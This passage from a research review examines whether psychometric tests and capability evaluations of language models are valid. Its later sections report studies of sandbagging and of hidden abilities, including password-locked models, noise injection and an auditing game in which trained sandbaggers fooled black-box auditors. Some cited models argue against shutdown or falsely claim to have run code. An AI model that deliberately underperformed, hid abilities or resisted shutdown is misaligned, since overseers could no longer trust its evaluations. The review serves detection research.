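In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers rephrased the items, but many changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. After the reversal, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items, and Llama 3.1 8B to only 28% of the racism items. A tester who had only rephrased the items would have thought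 these questionnaires reasonably reliable.

Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half the items in a questionnaire, which would take less work than writing new items with the opposite meaning. Nobody has yet tested whether this separates trait from bias.

### Models lean in different directions

The best-known response bias in people is the habit of agreeing, which psychologists call acquiescence. Early work suggested that models had a strong form of it. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. It measured "agree bias" as the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average reversed score on reverse-keyed items, which is 2b in the notation used here. This bias was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5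 and Llama 2, compared with an average near zero for people. GPT-4's bias was toward the top of the normal human range.

Other models lean toward disagreement. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts and concluded that in English they favor the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. Braun's own counts look more like a bias toward disagreement than toward a particular word. Offered a neutral choice, Llama 3.1 8B picked the first option, for example that a sentence was a definition, 2,915 times out of 3,394. When asked whether it agreed with that option, it said yes only 2,279 times. When asked whether it disagreed, it said no only 1,390 times, although a consistent model would have done so 2,915 times. All five models rejected the statement more often under both of these wordings than when offered the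 neutral choice. However, the double negative in the second question may have confused them.

Meyer and colleagues found biases both toward agreement and toward disagreement. They take this as evidence against sycophancy as the cause, since a habit of pleasing the user should make models lean toward agreement. Whatever the cause, testers can't remove the bias by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

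### Flattering answers pass the test

Balanced items don't remove every false impression. A model that always gives the answer that makes it look good will rate the forward-keyed agreeableness items 5 and the reverse-keyed items 1, for an estimated trait of 5 and a bias of 0. The formula counts this as a trait because the answers follow the content of the items, but the model may have learned only how an agreeable assistant describes itself.

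There is some evidence that a test can create a repeatable result. *Personality Without Persons?* gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and found that four of the five traits measured nearly the same thing, with correlations of at least 0.92. In people, the five traits are fairly distinct. The overlap could be explained by a general tendency to give admirable answers, or by the shift toward desirable traits that the study found after assistant training.

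### Do the scores predict behavior?

Jung and colleagues compared each questionnaire with a practical task. They had models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighborhoods to Black and white users moving to a new city, and advise people facing moral dilemmas. The correlations between scores and behavior were weak or negative. Models that scored low on sexism tended to write letters with more stereotyped language. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but praised a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit". In several model families, larger models scored lower on racism, but their neighborhood recommendations differed more between Black and white users.

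Each questionnaire had only one matching task, and counting words such as "warm" is a crude way to measure sexism, but the results still give reason for caution about agreement between questionnaires. Models' sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, much as theory and research on people would predict. Both scores came from the same method, so Campbell and Fiske would have found the correlation less convincing, but another researcher could easily have taken it as proof that the questionnaires worked. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or race may trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not.

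*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap for personality. Assistant training made questionnaire answers 40 to 45% less variable. But when the researchers tested 12 assistants on risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy, only about 24% of the links between self-rated traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected from research on people, when chance would give 50%. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but hardly changed how often it gave in to a user's opinion. In the largest Qwen model, 82% of the links ran in the expected direction, so the size of the gap may vary between models.

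*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* suggests that models' behavior is consistent enough to predict, at least when they give advice. The researchers turned questionnaire statements into realistic dilemmas and asked 25 models for a recommendation 20 times each. Even on dilemmas that divided people about evenly, more than 91% of a model's answers, on average, recommended the same action. Yet models that endorsed thinking before acting often recommended the impulsive choice. So self-reports and advice can both be quite repeatable and still disagree.

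### Isn't a stable bias a disposition too?

A defender of the questionnaires could correctly reply that a stable response bias is itself a disposition, since a model that leans toward high numbers had that tendency before anyone gave it the questionnaire. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found structured profiles in nine models across several questionnaires and languages. It similarly interprets the profile the models share as an "alignment-shaped response tendency" rather than as evidence of a human-like personality.

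A repeatable result can reflect a stable tendency other than the one the test is meant to measure. Someone who ticks "agree" out of politeness may do so every time, but that doesn't make them anxious. Similarly, when a tester reports a model's bias toward high numbers as neuroticism, the model does have the bias, but the apparent neuroticism is a product of the questionnaire.

The difference matters because the two dispositions predict different behavior. A neurotic model might check its work too often or give up after a setback. A model that favors high numbers will probably favor them on the next questionnaire, and might be too generous when it grades other models' answers. Even "favors high numbers" may be too broad, since the models' biases were less consistent between questionnaires and choice tasks than within either format.

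### Tests made for models

Meyer and colleagues don't conclude that models have no traits. They accept that stable profiles might appear with instruments designed for models, since many questionnaire items, such as "I like to go to parties", assume a body or a social life. *Personality Without Persons?* gives this possibility some support, because Big Five items had suitable content only after being adapted for models.

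But better items may not be enough. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and asked each model every question 30 times. The answers formed five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The instrument was excellent by the usual standards, with an alpha of at least 0.93 for every factor and correlations of at least 0.965 between sets of runs.

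Contreras then had 151 people rate the models' replies to ordinary prompts. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average. The ratings were noisy, but reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Raters agreed most about how guarded the models were, yet self-reported guardedness correlated with their ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, but that estimate is very uncertain with only 25 models. The question format may partly explain the mismatch, because the models ranked in an unrelated order when Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements.

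Questions about specific actions sometimes predict a model's behavior better than questions about broad traits. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that even in people, broad traits predict particular actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. They asked 11 models about specific actions, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards in a gambling game. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, but when the specific questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behavior at an average of 0.40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty.

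In that design, however, the model could see its earlier answers while it performed the task, so it may have been trying to stay consistent with them. When the researchers used separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy but survived for implicit bias, measured by having models match names from different social groups with good or bad words. Stereotyped matching recurred almost perfectly from one conversation to the next, which suggests that it comes from training. But when both parts were in one conversation, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias went on to show more of it, so a tester who relied on the stated intention would have ranked the models backward.

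Another approach is to have models rate words instead of describing themselves. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as morality, emotional intensity and gender association, five times for each word. They split the variance in ratings into four parts: agreement among the models, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's particular response to each word, and noise. The particular responses accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender association.

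These reactions can't come from a general preference for high numbers, because the analysis had already removed the effect of that preference. A model's unusual ratings on one quality were also easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the others than from another model's. This is good evidence that models differ in more than how they use a scale. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences would persist in other contexts or predict what a model does.

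## When prompting or fine-tuning raises a score, was the ability already there?

When a model fails a test and then passes it after a better prompt or extra training, it may already have had the ability, or the prompt or training may have supplied it. Repeating the test helps less with this question than it does with traits, because a model can have an ability it rarely shows, and fine-tuning changes the model between the first test and the second.

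### One success can be enough

To claim that a model has a capability, a tester needs only one success that guessing can't explain. A model that writes a complicated working program in one attempt out of fifty is unreliable, but it can do the task, since guessing doesn't produce such programs.

How much a single success proves depends on how easy the answer is to guess. If a tester asks a four-option multiple-choice question 16 times and counts only the best result, a model that picks at random has a 99% chance of passing, so a pass is worthless as evidence of ability. If the answer is a six-digit number, a model that guesses at random has about a 0.1% chance of hitting it in 1,000 attempts, so even one correct answer among them is very good evidence of ability.

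Random sampling can also uncover knowledge that a steadier test misses. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, point out that a model may hold a biomedical fact in its parameters without reliably producing it under deterministic decoding. So before training their model, they sampled its answers at random to find out which facts it already held. At temperature zero, the model might have given the same wrong answer on every rerun.

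Safety testers have another reason to look at the best result. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular use. An average over poor prompts isn't an upper bound, because a user may later find a better prompt.

### Prompts that supply the answer

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it give good answers across a representative set of inputs. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself provide the ability. For example, it can ask the model to translate French words like a professional translator, but it can't include a French-English dictionary.

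A tester can usually tell what a prompt contributed by reading it. Worked examples are harder to judge, because three solved long divisions might remind a model of a method it knows or show it one it doesn't. To check, the tester can replace the solutions with wrong ones in the same layout. If the score rises just as much, the model didn't learn long division from the examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt nobody has tried might elicit it.

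### The trouble with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that no known prompt does, but, like Martin's electro-fink, it may also create the ability it is meant to detect. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to evade safety tests whenever a prompt contains "2024". Even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, could probably learn to do this, so success after such training would be little evidence of what the model could do before.

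Testers can reduce the risk of teaching the model the ability by training it on tasks that differ from the test. But a model that was deliberately underperforming might then underperform only on the test tasks, where the training never corrected it.

The type of training also doesn't show whether the ability was already there. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and receives rewards, can each create an ability or draw out an existing one. Fine-tuning on good enough examples may teach the model behavior it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what it already did.

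### Abilities locked behind a password

One way to test elicitation methods is to hide an ability on purpose and see which methods recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with password-locked models, which they trained to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the coding experiments, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance when the password was present.

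Fine-tuning on good examples brought performance on code and mathematics close to the level with the password, and a single example was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. A later audit for sandbagging also trained on single examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, recovery took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. On a fourth task, explaining errors in code, performance rose quickly but stayed well below the level with the password. The reference explanations were probably worse than what the model could already write, since training on examples from the strong model itself closed the gap.

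The examples often didn't need to come from the subject being tested. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance on the others, and training on code could restore performance in mathematics. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password. A few examples of good coding can't teach mathematics, so these results are good evidence that the training restored an existing ability instead of creating one. However, examples from a subject that had never been locked were not very effective.

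When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they could with the password, however many examples they were trained on. Repeating this procedure would give a stable score that was far too low. The researchers say this weakens conclusions from evaluations like Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude model to elicit dangerous capabilities.

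The researchers also tried rewarding the model for correct answers without showing it any. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and error explanation, if the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start with. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved a problem and so gave few correct answers to reward.

These locks may have been unusually easy to break. Fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes, and the researchers had trained the hidden abilities to be as strong as possible before locking them. In an experiment with very small models, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to undo as locks added later.

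Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built a tougher lock using circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs:

| Task | What recovered the hidden ability |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Prompting worked on both kinds of lock, and steering failed |
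| Writing code, with the tougher lock | Only fine-tuning worked |

With only prompting and steering, repeated failures on the coding task would have looked like strong evidence that the model couldn't write the code, even though it could. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning where possible, and their results suggest that combining methods improves elicitation.

### Can a hundred numbers hold a skill?

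Ordinary fine-tuning may change all of a model's billions of parameters. If changing only a few is enough to produce an ability, those changes may hold too little information to encode the ability itself. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tested this by training only randomly chosen parameters. Adjusting 10 to 100 of them closed up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across several tasks, model sizes and model families.

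*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went further with a different method of making small changes. It brought a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, by training just 13 numbers. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, enough for 26 letters of text. No one could write instructions for solving word problems in that space, so nearly all of what the model needed to solve them must have been there already.

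That doesn't mean the model could already solve the problems in any useful sense. A model just out of pretraining may ramble, stop too early or put its answer where the grading software can't find it, and training a hundred parameters may be enough to correct this. Some of the recovered gap could therefore come from how the model presents its answers.

Comparing models helps show what the training data contributed. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that fine-tuning on just 29 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, but the gains were small or negative in the versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion. If the 29 solutions had contained everything needed, the smaller models should have benefited too. But larger models also tend to learn more from the same material, so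 this is only moderate evidence that the largest model could already reason.

### Excess description length

Counting parameters measures how much information a training run could have added to the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much useful information the run actually added. The measure starts from the loss on an example, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 93% gives a loss of about 0.1 bits.

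The excess description length, or EDL, of a training run on n examples is:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum in brackets is the number of bits needed to send all the answers to someone who has the questions and an identical copy of the model, and who trains the copy on each answer as it arrives. The second term is the number of bits needed to send n new answers using the finished model. The difference is the information the model learned from the data and can use on new examples.

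Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 examples, and its loss starts at 1 bit and ends at 0.1 bits. If the loss stays at 1 bit for 10 examples and then drops to 0.1 bits for the other 990, the sum is 10 + 99 = 109 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits gives an EDL of 9 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily over the whole run, it averages 0.55 bits, so the sum is 550 bits and the EDL is 450 bits. The starting and final scores are the same in both cases, but in the second, training had to add about 50 times as much information to the model.

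A low figure suggests the ability was latent. One example can be enough when the model only has to work out what the tester wants. Donoway and colleagues note that "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example shows which kind of answer to give. An ability the model lacks usually has several parts, and the model may not generalize until it has seen most of them. The EDL per example can therefore rise at first as the training set grows, while for a latent ability it falls from the start.

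The EDL is also zero when there is nothing to learn. If the answers are coin flips, the best possible loss is 1 bit per answer both during and after training, so the EDL is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 however long the training lasts. Memorizing the training answers doesn't raise it, because the second term uses new examples.

But the result depends on how the model was trained as well as on what it knew. If a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments after each example, had kept the loss at 1 bit for 100 examples instead of 10, the EDL would be 90 bits instead of 9. Comparisons are fair only when the training procedure is the same. The measure also doesn't show whether a better prediction comes from understanding, pattern matching or a shortcut.

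### Testing the measure on known cases

*Bits That Count* (2026) tests EDL on real models and finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families and had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, according to a preview of the experiments by Donoway and colleagues.

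In the most convincing experiment, the researchers taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operator signs, before training it on a task that used the skill, so they knew the skill was already present. The model then needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the task, and its pattern of learning changed from the one expected of teaching to the one expected of elicitation. When the researchers shuffled the answers at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should.

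Donoway and colleagues also measured how much information each trainable parameter could take before small-scale fine-tuning fell behind full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. They don't yet have a theory that explains these limits, so the same numbers may not separate elicitation from teaching in other models.

### Training on coin tosses

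Random rewards are a more extreme test because they contain no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. Correct rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. One possible explanation is that the model could already do most of the mathematics and the training only elicited that ability.

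However, the model had probably seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the Qwen model became better at predicting the answers to these problems, and worse at predicting the text as a whole, as training with incorrect rewards continued. They traced the effect to particular layers and could strengthen or suppress it by adjusting units there. The training brought out something already in the model, largely its memory of the answers.

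The evidence is mixed on problems that the model can't have seen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated calculations. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and could surpass its Max@16 score, the best result in 16 attempts. Random and incorrect rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. The gains from correct rewards look more like learning, although 16 attempts may be too few to show everything the model could do. But Yan and colleagues found a small gain on a clean benchmark, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that the model was learning to lay out its answers or drawing on latent ability.

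*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems, so memory of a benchmark can't be the whole explanation. One experiment compared two saved copies of the model OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in the next stage, which used more carefully selected data. Both copies trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the responses came from the earlier copy, that copy started at 2.5% accuracy and never finished above 9.5%. The later copy started at 13.5%, and its best run reached 80%.

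That best run was exceptional, since the later copy gained only 4.5 points on average. The tester also needs the correct answers to identify the best run, so selecting it brings back some information about correctness. But choosing one run out of 16 supplies at most 4 bits, which is very little information for teaching arithmetic. It seems safe to conclude only that the later copy was much closer than the earlier one to being able to do the problems.

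Mao and colleagues also show that models with the same score can differ in how much they improve with training. Two copies of OLMo each scored 3.5%, but when the researchers trained them by rewarding correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Retesting the copies before this training could have repeatedly confirmed the 3.5% without revealing the difference.

### What does repetition add?

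These results suggest repeating the evaluation with different nudges, meaning small changes that raise the score. The ability was probably there before if many nudges with little in common unlock it, and probably wasn't if success depends on what the training data taught. This argument applies Campbell and Fiske's reasoning about different methods to training. It is not an established test, but the experiments give some idea of how well it works.

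The evidence supports the first half fairly well. Coding examples unlocked mathematical ability in the password-locked models, and researchers already knew that ability was there. Models taught a skill in advance needed far less training to learn a later task. But the Qwen results show that a model can pass the same test by having memorized the answers, so the tester needs problems the model hasn't seen as well as new ways of prompting or fine-tuning it.

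Learning the answer format can also raise a score when the model lacks the ability being tested. A model that knows no chemistry might score 0% on a four-option chemistry test because it answers in long paragraphs, which the grading software marks as wrong. Correct examples, wrong examples, random rewards and a change to 50 parameters could each teach it to reply with a single letter, and it would then score about 25% by guessing. Getting the same gain from four very different methods therefore wouldn't show that the model already knew chemistry. The loss would also fall quickly, so the early part of the run would look like elicitation of an existing ability.

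Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. A tester can also fine-tune one copy of the model on correct answers and another on shuffled answers in the same format. If both copies reach 25%, they have learned only the format. If both reach 70%, the model must have known much of the chemistry beforehand, because shuffled answers can't teach it. If the shuffled copy reaches 25% and the other reaches 70%, the correct answers may have taught the model chemistry, or the model may have needed them to bring out what it already knew.

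Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens and trained a copy of OLMo with random rewards. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and finish with the answer on a marked line, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model couldn't have learned arithmetic from random tokens, so it must have largely had the ability already, but some of the gain may have come from practicing the layout the instruction described.

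Failure to draw out an ability is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because drawing out an existing ability can also require the right data. The locked models had all the abilities being tested, yet rewards failed to recover much of their mathematics, mediocre examples left them well below their real level, and steering didn't work even on multiple-choice questions. A failed attempt may therefore mostly reflect the method or data used, whereas one that succeeds without supplying the answer is good evidence of what the model already had.

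### How large should the nudge be?

The amount of training matters as well as its content. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied the idea to propensities. They trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. For example, one model flattered users and another argued against being shut down. Each model had a control that always behaved well, and ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish the models from their controls.

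The researchers then fine-tuned each pair on 450 blatant examples of the hidden behavior, letting only 5% of the trainable parameters change. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behavior picked it up more strongly than the control did. When too few parameters could change, neither model learned the behavior, and when too many could, both did, so the difference disappeared. Learning to misbehave is therefore evidence that the behavior was already there only if the model learns it more easily than a comparable model does, or more easily than it learns some unrelated behavior.

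A test on an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gave a similar result. An earlier search had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When fine-tuning could change only 5% of the parameters, false claims about running code reached 64% of their level under unrestricted fine-tuning, while the other two behaviors stayed at zero.

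The method needs examples of the suspected behavior, and Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it gives false alarms or misses a real tendency. The right dose also varies between experiments. Google's Gemma 3 needed 15 to 25% of the parameters to reproduce its known tendency to express distress in one experiment, while 5% was enough in another. A tester would have to try several doses on both the model and its controls, and repeat the training with different seeds.

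Elicitation may get harder as models improve. Redwood Research points out that people can't demonstrate more skill than they have or reward good work they don't recognize. Even when people are good at a task, their way of doing it may not suit a model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training the agents to imitate the experts could make them perform worse than they would on their own.

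## Can an unstable result come from a real property, such as an ability the model hides?

A person who is gentle with the powerful and aggressive with the weak has a real disposition, but their aggression will look unstable to anyone who measures it without recording who the person is with. A language model can likewise do well in some conditions and badly in others because of a lasting property. If it is hiding an ability, an unexplained change in its score between conditions is the evidence a tester is looking for, and averaging it away as noise would be a mistake.

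### If-then profiles

Psychologists argued about this for decades. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb recorded how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp, such as how much each boy talked at meals and how much time he spent alone. If some boys were simply more outgoing than others, they should have stood out in most situations. But the average correlation between situations was only about 0.14 (Mischel, 2004, *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*). In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, Mischel used many such results to argue that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong place. Most personality psychologists read the book as an attack on their field.

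The most popular reply was to average over more situations, which does work. By the same formula as Cronbach's alpha, an average over 21 situations that correlate at 0.14 has a reliability of about 0.77, so some boys really were more outgoing on the whole. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) objected that averaging also throws away the pattern of when each person behaves in a certain way. They called these patterns "if...then..." relations, such as a person doing X if A happens but Y if B happens.

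Their evidence came from another summer camp, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded how the child behaved in five situations: when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers compared each child with the camp's average for that situation, so the profile showed only how the child differed from the others. Then they split each child's incidents into two sets and correlated the two profiles. If the differences had been noise, the correlations would have averaged zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk. One child was far more aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, while another was most aggressive when a child made a friendly approach. The correlations are modest,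 so a lot of the variation was noise, but some of it came from stable differences in how the children responded to each situation.

Suppose a model scores 90% on a chemistry test when the prompt looks like homework and 30% when it looks like an exam. Repeating either prompt gives nearly the same score each time. But a tester who mixes the two kinds of prompt without recording which is which will see scores with a standard deviation of about 30 points, and will probably conclude that the test is useless. In generalizability theory, this variation counts as error for anyone who wants a single score that covers both kinds of prompt, even though the gap between the two scores is a stable property of the model.

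*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts that made models more aware of being tested also made them underperform, except on coding tasks. There, the models' reasoning included an intention to underperform, but the code they wrote was correct.

### How clinicians detect feigned impairment

Someone claiming compensation for a head injury has a reason to do badly on a memory test. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* describes a way to detect such faking, the Test of Memory Malingering, in which people see 50 simple drawings and then try to recognize each one. The test is easier than it looks. Patients with real brain disorders do quite well on it, but people who are faking often don't know that and do much worse. A score below 45 suggests faking.

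An extremely low score is stronger evidence. Each question on the test offers two drawings, so a person with no memory of them would get about 25 right by guessing and would score 15 or less only about 0.3% of the time. Someone who scores 10 almost certainly recognized many of the right answers and avoided them. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* treats scores significantly below chance as a sign of malingering.

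Clinicians can also check for faking by repeating a test, since a person who is faking has to remember how badly they did last time. But people with real injuries can be inconsistent too. *Statistical Issues in TBI Clinical Studies* describes an experiment in which Bleiberg and colleagues tested six people with past brain injuries and six healthy people 30 times over four days. The healthy people improved steadily with practice. The injured people's results were erratic, even though they had all returned to their previous work and social lives.

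The *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* separates detecting an invalid result from deciding that a person is malingering. Malingering requires intent and an external incentive, such as money or avoiding military service. The statement advises clinicians to use several measures before concluding that someone is malingering, since an invalid score may have another cause, such as hostility to the test.

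AI researchers have borrowed these ideas to look for sandbagging, which means hiding an ability by performing below it on a test. A developer might make a model sandbag to avoid regulation, or a model might do it without being told to.

### Do models told to fail score below chance?

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the clinicians' method on three small models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, once normally and once after being told to underperform deliberately. The questions had ten options, so guessing would give a score of 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

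Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 largely ignored the instruction to do badly. Llama 3 followed it by shifting toward options E and F, which together made up 58% of its answers, regardless of which option was correct. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, the instruction raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points.

Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers when the instruction was more specific. When they were told to pick the least likely option, Qwen's economics score fell from 54.6% to 2.4%, and Phi's fell from 52.2% to 3.0%. They had to know many of the answers to score that low. A score above chance therefore doesn't prove that a model is trying its best. The same is true of people, since few malingerers score below chance.

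The questions had always listed their options in the same order, so Llama might have been reacting to the content of the options at E and F rather than to the letters. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), moved each question's options to new positions. Llama chose E for 51.2% of questions before the change and 49.9% after. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

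Yet Llama gave the same letter to the same question only 37.3% of the time, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for a fixed habit. Two unrelated sets of answers with these letter frequencies would match about 31% of the time. So the individual answers were close to unpredictable, but the overall preference for the middle of the list hardly changed. A tester who only checked whether each answer recurred would have called the result unstable and missed this preference.

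Cacioli suggests using a sudden preference for a few positions as a warning sign that is easy to check. But it has appeared in only one model that obeyed an explicit instruction, and nobody knows how often other stressful prompts would cause the same shift in an honest model. More capable models may also underperform without showing this preference.

### Adding noise to a model's weights

Another method changes the model instead of the questions. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added small random numbers to models' weights. This noise should lower an honest model's score. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever is suppressing the ability before it does much harm to the ability itself, so the score may rise.

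The researchers tried increasing amounts of noise with five random seeds and calculated an improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

A ratio of 1.5 means that the best noisy version scored 50% higher than the original. These are some of the results:

| Model and test | Ratio when not sandbagging | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
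| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Password-locked DeepSeek 7B, arithmetic word problems | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, arithmetic word problems | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Mistral Large had instructions to perform as well as possible, but it also read a developer's note saying that the company would not deploy it if it did too well on the mathematics questions. For the comparison in the middle column, the note said that the company would not deploy it if it did poorly.

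The ratio tends to overstate what the noise recovered. Each test picks the best of about 500 noisy versions, which will often beat the original by luck. This may be why the ratio is usually slightly above 1 even for honest models. A very low starting score inflates the ratio further. Since no score can exceed 100%, Phi-3-medium must have started below 10%, well under the 25% that guessing gives on questions with four options. The researchers had told it to answer incorrectly, which is closer to Cacioli's "least likely" instruction than to a general request to underperform. Noise that only scrambled its answers would have raised its score toward 25%. The DeepSeek result is better evidence of a hidden ability because guessing rarely solves a word problem.

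### The auditing game

These experiments mostly used models that had simply been told to do badly. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published a harder trial with two outside partners, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared two sandbagging models and three honest ones, and a blue team had to work out which were which.

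In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity, but could not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. It suspected all three honest models, and the only model it confidently judged fit to deploy was a sandbagger. Training the sandbaggers to conceal their abilities had defeated the black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

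One of the honest models was a copy of a weak model that the blue team already knew and trusted, with extra layers added that did nothing. The added layers made it look larger, so the team expected it to be more capable. As a result, ordinary mistakes, such as repeating commands that had already failed, looked deliberate to them.

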